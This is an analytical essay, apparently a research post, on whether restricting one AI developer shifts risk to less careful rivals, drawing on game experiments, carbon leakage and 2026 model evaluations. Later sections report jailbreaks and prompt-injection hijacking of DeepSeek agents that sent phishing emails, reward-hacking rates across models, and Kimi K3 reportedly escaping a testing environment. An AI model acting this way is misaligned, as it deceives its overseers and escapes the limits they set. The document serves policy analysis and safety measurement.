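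GPT-5.4-nano's average over those rounds was 54%, close to the human average of 56%, but the model played differently from people. Pham and colleagues compared the first five rounds of every race with eleven common patterns. People displayed all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them. GPT-5-nano was much more uniform, with 95% of its races in three patterns.

The language models also differed in which factors predicted their choices. In a statistical model that predicts each choice, the rival's last move carries 48% of the weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4% for GPT-5-nano. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the companies carries the most weight.

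Instructions could override these differences. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as strongly risk-seeking rather than strongly risk-averse, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A simulation that uses a language model to represent an AI developer may therefore mostly reflect how its designers wrote the prompt.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

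### Races with three to five companies

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played the versions with more companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Higher risk did not reliably make either model more careful. With five companies, both chose Unsafe slightly more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 10%.

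These results provide little evidence for or against the theoretical prediction that additional competitors make safety harder to sustain. Each combination of model, risk and number of companies had only ten races, and there was no matching two-company version. The payoffs also changed with the number of companies. Under the game's formula, a round in which everyone chooses Safe gives each company 1 point with two companies, 0.33 with three, 0 with four and −0.2 with five. A model that took more risks in a larger race might have been reacting to the lower payoff for safety.

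In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. With a risk-seeking executive, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading or tied. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal occurs because frequent risk-takers reach the front, not because leading makes the model reckless. Among the human participants, too, winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

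### When the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff

A setback in the race game hurts only the company that suffers it. Economists have also studied games in which the least careful player determines the result for everyone. In the classic experiment, by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each person earned

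0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earns 1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and 0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Someone who chooses 7 when another person chooses 1 earns only 0.10. Unlike the race game, this game never rewards a player for being less careful than everyone else, because going one level below the others saves 0.10 in effort but loses 0.20. Any effort level is therefore an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all players prefer the equilibrium at 7.

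Groups quickly fell to the lowest effort and stayed there, according to *When and Why?*, a survey by Devetag and Ortmann (2006). Later experiments with 6 to 14 people had the same result. Pairs who played together repeatedly reached the highest effort, but people who changed partners did not.

Coordinating on 7 is much harder in larger groups, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose every other player chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. A single partner must therefore be more than 50% likely to choose 7, while each of 15 others deciding independently must be more than about 95% likely to do so. Even pairs can fail to coordinate if effort is expensive. In experiments by Goeree and Holt with changing partners, people reached the best outcome more often when effort cost less.

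Standards can therefore collapse even when nobody gains by racing, because people doubt one another. Two developers that deal with each other for years are more likely to maintain standards than a dozen that do not. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that failure to coordinate is probably the exception, because researchers have found so many ways to prevent it. But Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, observe that even with these methods, groups of more than seven hardly ever reached the best outcome and stayed there.

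### Promises, growing groups and exclusion

Communication can prevent the collapse. Devetag and Ortmann describe a two-player game in which each player could take a guaranteed 800 or try for 1,000, which paid nothing unless the other player tried too. Failures to coordinate disappeared when both players could send messages, but not when only one could. By analogy, developers may achieve more by exchanging commitments than one company would by announcing that it will slow down.

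Messages help less if the sender benefits from being believed whatever it plans to do. In a variant of the game, the cautious choice paid 900 if the other player tried for 1,000 and 700 if not. Even a player who planned to be cautious therefore gained if the other took the risk, and the evidence suggests that messages were less effective. An AI developer that gains customers whenever its rival slows down is in a similar position, so its rival has reason to doubt its promises.

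Groups can also do better by starting small. If new members join slowly and know what the group has achieved, members can keep making a high effort as the group grows. This gives some support to Amodei's plan to begin with companies in democratic countries and bring in authoritarian governments later, although the experiments involved at most a dozen people with the same interests.

Riedl and colleagues let players in groups of 8 and 24 choose their partners over 30 rounds, with two people interacting only if both agreed. Each person's payoff depended on the lowest effort among their partners and rose with the number of partners. In both group sizes, effort fell to inefficient levels over time when players could not choose partners, but quickly reached the highest level when they could. Choosing partners also raised overall earnings by 40% to 60%. Players who started with high effort excluded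 those who did not, and the excluded players then raised their effort and were let back in. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), adds that choosing partners helped even when exclusion cost the excluded person nothing.

Excluding a careless AI developer would offer less protection than exclusion did in the experiment, where an excluded player's low effort no longer affected everyone else's payoff. If chip suppliers or customers refuse to deal with a careless company, it may become more careful to win them back, but until then it can still cause a disaster that harms the companies that excluded it.

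### How a restriction could change each player's care

If a restriction forced one player in the race game to choose Safe every time, its rival would see only Safe moves. People in the experiments took fewer risks after seeing a Safe move. If the Safe move caused that caution, the restriction would make the rival more careful and so lower the safety differential, *k*. Even a small increase in the rival's care could matter if the rival already has much more capability than the restricted developer gives up.

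Participants saw their rival's choice after every round, but developers cannot always observe one another's precautions and will not respond to those they cannot see.

A restriction might instead slow a developer while leaving it free to choose its own precautions, as a cap on computing power does. Suppose this turns a one-step lead into a one-step deficit, and that players who are level choose Unsafe half the time. The human data imply that, just after two Safe moves, the restricted player's chance of choosing Unsafe rises from 43% to 57%, while its rival's falls from 57% to 43%. If risk is proportional to these chances, *k* falls from about 1.3 to 0.75. Part of that fall comes from the restricted player becoming more dangerous, so the lower *k* is not purely good news.

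Just after two Unsafe moves, the same calculation gives the opposite result. The restricted player becomes more careful, its rival becomes less careful, and *k* rises from about 0.8 to 1.2. The data therefore only weakly support the 2013 model's prediction that the restricted player becomes less careful and its rival more careful, and they do so only in a race that is still safe.

In the race game, an accident hurt only the player who had it, which also limits what the game can show about a shared catastrophe. A player who was certain to lose could take risks without consequence. Trailing players might gamble less if an accident destroyed both players' earnings. The bonuses were also small, at no more than £5 per participant.

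All players in the race game and the weakest-link games have the same options, and nothing that one player gives up passes to another. These experiments therefore provide no estimate of the displacement fraction, though they can suggest how *k* might respond to a restriction.

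## Measured displacement and measured differences in safety

Estimates of displacement have to come from markets where someone has faced a restriction. Climate economists have studied such markets for decades, because a carbon price in one country can push emissions into another.

### Carbon leakage

When a government makes companies pay to emit carbon dioxide, some production moves to places where emissions are free. Economists call the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere carbon leakage. The leakage rate is

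(rise in emissions outside the regulated area) / (fall in emissions inside it).

At a rate of 30%, a cut of 100 tonnes at home adds 30 tonnes abroad, and the world emits 70 tonnes less.

This rate corresponds to the product *dk*, not to *d* alone. Suppose a country's steelmakers cut output by 100 tonnes, and foreign plants that emit 1.5 times as much per tonne replace 20 of those tonnes. Then *d* is 20%, *k* is 1.5 and the leakage rate is 30%. Anyone who uses a leakage rate to estimate *d* will therefore guess a little high if foreign plants are dirtier. A carbon price becomes harmful when leakage passes 100%, just as an AI restriction does when *dk* passes 1.

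*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on schemes in which companies trade a limited number of permits to emit. In 25 simulation studies, leakage ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. The leakage rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower for each additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covered. In one simulation, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's effort. Border tariffs and similar measures lowered the leakage rate by about 9 percentage points.

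Leakage is much higher when a small country acts alone. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) simulates a carbon tax in Denmark and finds a leakage rate of around 70%, which it attributes to EU climate policies. A likely reason is that Denmark shares an emissions cap with its neighbours, so companies elsewhere in the EU can use the permits that Danish companies no longer need.

Studies of what happened after schemes began found different results. Chen and colleagues pooled the more reliable ones and found no statistically significant effect on international trade, or on the emissions that companies shift to their own subsidiaries. The pooled effect on electricity traded between American states was positive but uncertain. Only investment showed a clear effect. Companies in the EU and in China's pilot schemes put more of their new investment outside the regulated areas, in the Chinese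 case at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. The pooled figures are effect sizes in mixed units, so they cannot be read as leakage rates.

The weak effect on trade may partly reflect good policy design, since most of those studies cover the early years of the EU scheme, when governments gave free permits to the industries most likely to leave. Studies of single companies or plants also cannot measure total leakage across an economy. The investment result is the most relevant to AI because a rival's future capability depends on where money for chips and research goes.

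### How leakage can exceed 100%

Leakage exceeds 100% when the relocated activity is dirtier than the activity it replaces and enough of it moves. If foreign plants in the steel example replaced 80 tonnes instead of 20, the leakage rate would be 120%. *Economic and environmental effects of unilateral climate actions* (2014) warns that unilateral climate policy can harm the global climate, and finds that whether the leakage rate is positive or negative depends on how easily buyers can replace one product with another.

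Leakage can also occur through fuel markets. Chen and colleagues describe a study of American electricity by Daubanes and others, which put leakage at 42%. As power companies switched from coal to gas, the United States exported more coal and the world produced more gas. Counting both could push total leakage above 100%, because the coal one region gives up becomes cheaper for everyone else. Most models leave out this trade in fuel.

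An AI restriction can free up resources in the same way. If a developer stops training, its rivals may be able to rent the chips and hire the researchers it no longer needs. A study that counted only customers who switched would miss this.

### Why AI may leak more, or less

A steel buyer who changes supplier has to ship steel, but a programmer can switch models by editing a line of code, and anyone can copy an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained weights) for almost nothing. AI use should therefore move faster and further than steel production does.

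The capability to build stronger models should move more slowly, because frontier training needs large numbers of advanced chips. A rival that gains customers but cannot get more chips may even have to move some chips from training to serving those customers. That would lower *d* for a time, though the rival would later use the extra revenue to buy more chips.

In Tokyo and the neighbouring prefecture of Saitama, companies under an emissions scheme also cut emissions at their unregulated sites, probably because they applied the same energy savings everywhere. Diffusion produces a similar effect in AI, known as negative leakage in the emissions case, because followers that copy a leader slow down when the leader does.

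The coverage result suggests that *d* depends heavily on who a limit covers. An AI company that holds back alone is like Denmark, because its close competitors face no matching limit. A rule for every American developer would be more like the EU and China acting together. However, the carbon estimates cannot be used to predict how much *d* would fall, because chips and talent are not traded like steel.

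Abiri doubts that regulation drives investment away, and argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. The investment results for carbon suggest the opposite. Both could be right if companies avoid rules that raise their costs, such as a cap on training compute, and welcome rules that mainly clarify what the law requires.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

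The best natural experiment on AI displacement so far began in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. The government lifted the order on 1 July. Neither Anthropic nor its customers chose the timing, so a change in behaviour on those dates probably resulted from the order or its lifting.

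*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the suspension to study Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It compares how often Fable 5 users and a control group got their code changes merged before, during and after the suspension. Many Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model, rather than to a rival's model. If the finding in the title is right, they also had less reason to leave Anthropic than Fable 5's test scores suggest. But a study of Claude Code alone cannot show how many people switched to a competitor's tool.

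*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, looks for those people on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. The table compares five developers' shares of OpenRouter's traffic, measured in tokens (pieces of text), in the week of Fable 5's release and the last full week of the suspension.

| Developer | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change in percentage points |
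|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |

The post concludes that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June at a tenth of Fable 5's price, and the daily figures suggest that this release contributed more to Z.ai's gain than the suspension did. On the three days between the suspension and the release, two of which fell on a weekend, traffic to Z.ai's older model was 36 to 50 billion tokens a day, below its earlier average of 63 billion. On the day of the release, Z.ai's traffic rose to 262 billion.

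Between those two weeks, Z.ai also gained far more weekly traffic than Anthropic lost, about 1.8 trillion tokens compared with about 0.3 trillion. Z.ai's gain is calculated using the post's daily figures in place of an early share listed as zero. Dividing Z.ai's gain by Anthropic's loss gives a displacement fraction of more than 5, which makes no sense as a measure of customers who left Anthropic. Most of Z.ai's growth must have come from other developers' customers or from new use.

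In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that some new models on OpenRouter mainly take users from competitors, while others mainly attract new users. Apps also commonly use several models at once. A customer can therefore start using GLM-5.2 without using Anthropic's models any less, so a rival's growth does not measure how many customers switched. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. OpenAI had less than 5% of the traffic there, and people who choose a marketplace of models can probably switch more easily than most.

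A restriction can also drive away customers it never cut off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. It adds that some states treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American pressure, although China could restrict its companies' future models too. Such purchases could continue long after a suspension ends, and comparing June with July would miss them.

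### Switching is not the same as new capability

Even a perfect count of switching customers would not measure *d*, because a customer who moves to a rival's existing model gives that rival no new dangerous capability.

Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 dispute illustrates the difference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the same level of capability. If so, anyone who wanted that capability could have got it from another model within minutes. Nearly all the use would have moved, but OpenAI would have gained no new capability, and the suspension would have removed very little risk.

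A rival could gain new capability by raising money from investors. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government.) Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in mid-July, and it planned a second listing to raise more capital. At the July value, selling 2% of the company in new shares would raise more than ten times its 2025 revenue. So if a restriction led investors to put money into a rival, that money could strengthen the rival much more than revenue from customers who switched. But Z.ai's value also rose because it had built a good model, and nobody has separated that effect from the effect of restrictions.

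The pauses of late 2026 provide even less evidence about where training goes. OpenAI had paused internal training and Anthropic had promised to delay its next model. Zvi recorded in *AI #195* that by mid-November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google and the maker of the Qwen models had new models too. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on one index of general capability, so OpenAI had evidently stayed near the front.

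That is weak evidence about *d*, because models released in November depend on training decisions made months earlier. The pauses were also short, two leading developers held back at around the same time, and companies rarely disclose how many chips they use for each project. If a competitor did hire researchers or rent chips because of a pause, outside observers would probably not know.

No clean estimate of *d* exists for AI. The Fable 5 data come closest to measuring switches in use, but the launch of GLM-5.2 confounds them. No one has directly measured *d* for growth in dangerous capability. For now, values from carbon markets can serve as a rough range.

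### Government tests of Chinese models

For *k* there are at least direct comparisons between developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covered three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI, which is part of NIST, the US standards agency, found two large gaps in security:

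- When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- AI agents based on that model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

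The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. The department's interest in that conclusion is a reason to look for confirmation from other sources, although it does not make the measurements wrong.

In later tests, the same agency found a less uniform gap. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 through 31 public hijacking attacks in July 2026, and none succeeded. The model also refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that required developing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. *k* for Z.ai could look close to 1 or very large, depending on which of these tests one chose.

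The British and American institutes also tested ability in their joint report on a model from a third Chinese developer, Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. But the model was much less good at them than the leading American models, which the institutes tested with some safeguards disabled. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the American models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

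So Kimi K3 was more willing but less able. It could still do damage, since it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

### Independent comparisons

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a newer set of tests that does not divide developers by country. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched the tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The last column below is the second rate divided by the first.

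| Test | Lower rate | Higher rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests, common jailbreak (CAISI, 2025) | American models, 8% | DeepSeek R1-0528, 94% | 12 |
| Reward hacking (Gray Swan, 2026) | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Google Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | 79 |
| Reward hacking (Gray Swan, 2026) | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2, 4.1% | xAI Grok 4.7, 50.9% | 12 |
| Prompt injection (Gray Swan, 2026) | Google Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% | 41 |

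Open-weight models generally did worse, but the model that reward hacked most in the table is a closed model from Google, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best. A single value of *k* for a whole developer hides differences this large among its models. The largest ratio is the least stable because its denominator is very small. If GPT-6.2 Astra's rate had been 1.6% instead of 0.8%, the ratio would have fallen from 79 to 39.

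Safety indices rate companies rather than models. Seven experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using public evidence and survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a campaign group, averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek scored 0.47, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

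Dividing Anthropic's grade by DeepSeek's doesn't give the safety differential between them, because grades have no natural zero. The institute counts an F as 0 and an A as 4, which makes the ratio 2.66/0.47, or 5.7. If it had counted an F as 1 and an A as 5, the same grades would give 3.66/1.47, or 2.5.

The index is more useful as evidence about practices. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and DeepSeek had published no safety framework. They gave no company more than a C− for existential safety, the area closest to the catastrophes that race models describe. If nobody knows how to control a much more capable system, a careful developer's precautions may do little to reduce existential risk, and *k* could be close to 1 for that risk even while it is large for misuse.

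The gap may also be shrinking because the leading developers are becoming less careful. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. If their precautions get worse while DeepSeek's stay the same, *k* falls and the break-even displacement rises. Restricting the leaders then looks more attractive, but only because they have become more dangerous.

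### From compliance rates to catastrophe

*k* compares the chance of catastrophe per unit of capability. The ratio of 94% to 8%, often the first candidate for *k*, instead compares the chance that two models answer one bad request. That ratio also changes greatly depending on whether it is calculated from answers, refusals or odds. DeepSeek's model was 12 times as likely to answer, the American models were 15 times as likely to refuse, and the odds of an answer differed by a factor of 180.

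The gap shrinks if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has an independent 8% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance of at least one success is 57% after ten attempts and 92% after 30. A model that answers 94% of the time will almost certainly have answered by then, so the ratio between the two models' chances of answering falls from 12 on the first attempt to about 1.8 after ten and 1.1 after 30. In practice a company can ban a user who keeps trying, which would preserve more of the gap.

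A plan with several steps has the opposite effect. If an attacker needs answers to three separate requests and gets one chance at each, the ratio of about 12 is cubed, which gives about 1,600 when the unrounded ratio is used. The same measured rates can therefore give a *k* of almost 1 or a *k* in the thousands, depending on how the attack works.

A model that answers every question about a weapon but gets the difficult steps wrong adds little danger. The Kimi K3 results suggest that a more compliant model can be less capable. To estimate the danger, an evaluator would therefore have to multiply compliance by ability, then account for how often people attempt misuse and how often other defences fail.

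For open-weight models, the measured rate is at best a lower limit, because CAISI points out that people who run such a model themselves can remove its refusals. GLM-5.2 scores well on malicious requests, but its refusals protect against casual users and hardly at all against competent ones, so *k* for misuse could be higher than the refusal tests imply.

Refusal rates are even weaker evidence about loss of control, because in that case no user asks for harm. Reward hacking is somewhat more relevant, since it involves a model pursuing something other than its developer's aim, but cheating on a programming test is still very different from evading the developer's authority.

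### How far open-weight models trail

The time displaced capability takes to reach a careless developer limits how soon it could do harm. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It fitted one ability score to each model, treating benchmark tasks like exam questions, and then estimated when American models had reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's score. The benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose implied a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI fixed its tests in advance and included some that were not public.

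GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025. Its cyber capability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier in February 2026. Within weeks, Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on the cyber tests. These results suggest that a dangerous capability reaches open-weight models roughly four to eight months after an American company releases it. The lag would be longer if measured from when a company first builds the capability privately.

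Most of that capability would have arrived without any restriction, so it does not count towards *d*. Suppose an open-weight developer would match a certain American model in eight months, and new customers and investors speed it up by 10%. It would then match the model about three weeks early. The displaced risk is the risk from its own model during those three weeks, plus the effect of the head start on its later models. A restriction of two or three months would end before any of this happened.

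A close competitor could respond much sooner. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 tied on one index, so if either company withheld a capability, the other could probably supply it almost immediately. Capability may therefore spread fastest between developers with similar precautions, where *k* is small, and reach those with the fewest precautions months later. That delay also gives software companies time to fix flaws.

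### Breaches at careful developers

The two developers with the best grades in the safety index, Anthropic and OpenAI, were also responsible for the 2026 breaches of Hugging Face and other real systems. Careless developers have had similar incidents. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department that Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment in August.

These incidents are evidence against the idea that careful developers pose almost no risk themselves. If the total danger is modest, a very large *k* would require that idea to be true. The incidents may also show that capability can grow faster than precautions. A stronger model finds more ways out of a test environment, so a careful company at the frontier can have more breaches than a careless company with a weaker model, even if the careful company has better safeguards per unit of capability.

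However, they provide no estimate of *k*. A company that tests its models for dangerous abilities creates more opportunities for this kind of accident, and one that publishes its failures will appear to have more of them. The counts are also very small. If two developers each had one breach in the same number of comparable tests, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their breach rates would run from about 0.01 to 78.

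### Which values pass break-even

The table gives *dk* for a range of values that the evidence does not rule out. Cells in bold are above break-even, assuming hazards are additive.

| Safety differential | *d* = −10% | *d* = 5% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 30% | *d* = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | **1.4** |
| *k* = 5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | **1.5** | **3.5** |
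| *k* = 12 | −1.2 | 0.6 | **1.2** | **3.6** | **8.4** |

A displacement of 30% is close to the average in the carbon simulations, and 70% is the figure for Denmark, a small actor with unrestricted neighbours. The two lower positive values fit a short restriction in a market where chips are scarce. The negative column applies if followers lose more from having less to copy than they gain in customers and money. A *k* of 1 or 2 seems reasonable for displacement from one leading American developer to another. The bottom row uses CAISI's jailbreak ratio without adjustment, and that ratio could be much too high or much too low.

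Most real restrictions would send capability to several places at once. If 25% went to a close competitor with *k* = 1 and 5% to an open-weight developer with *k* = 12, the total would be 0.25 + 0.6, or 0.85, just below break-even. If the open-weight developer received 7% instead, the total would be 1.09. This difference of two percentage points reverses the result, and no current method could detect a difference that small.
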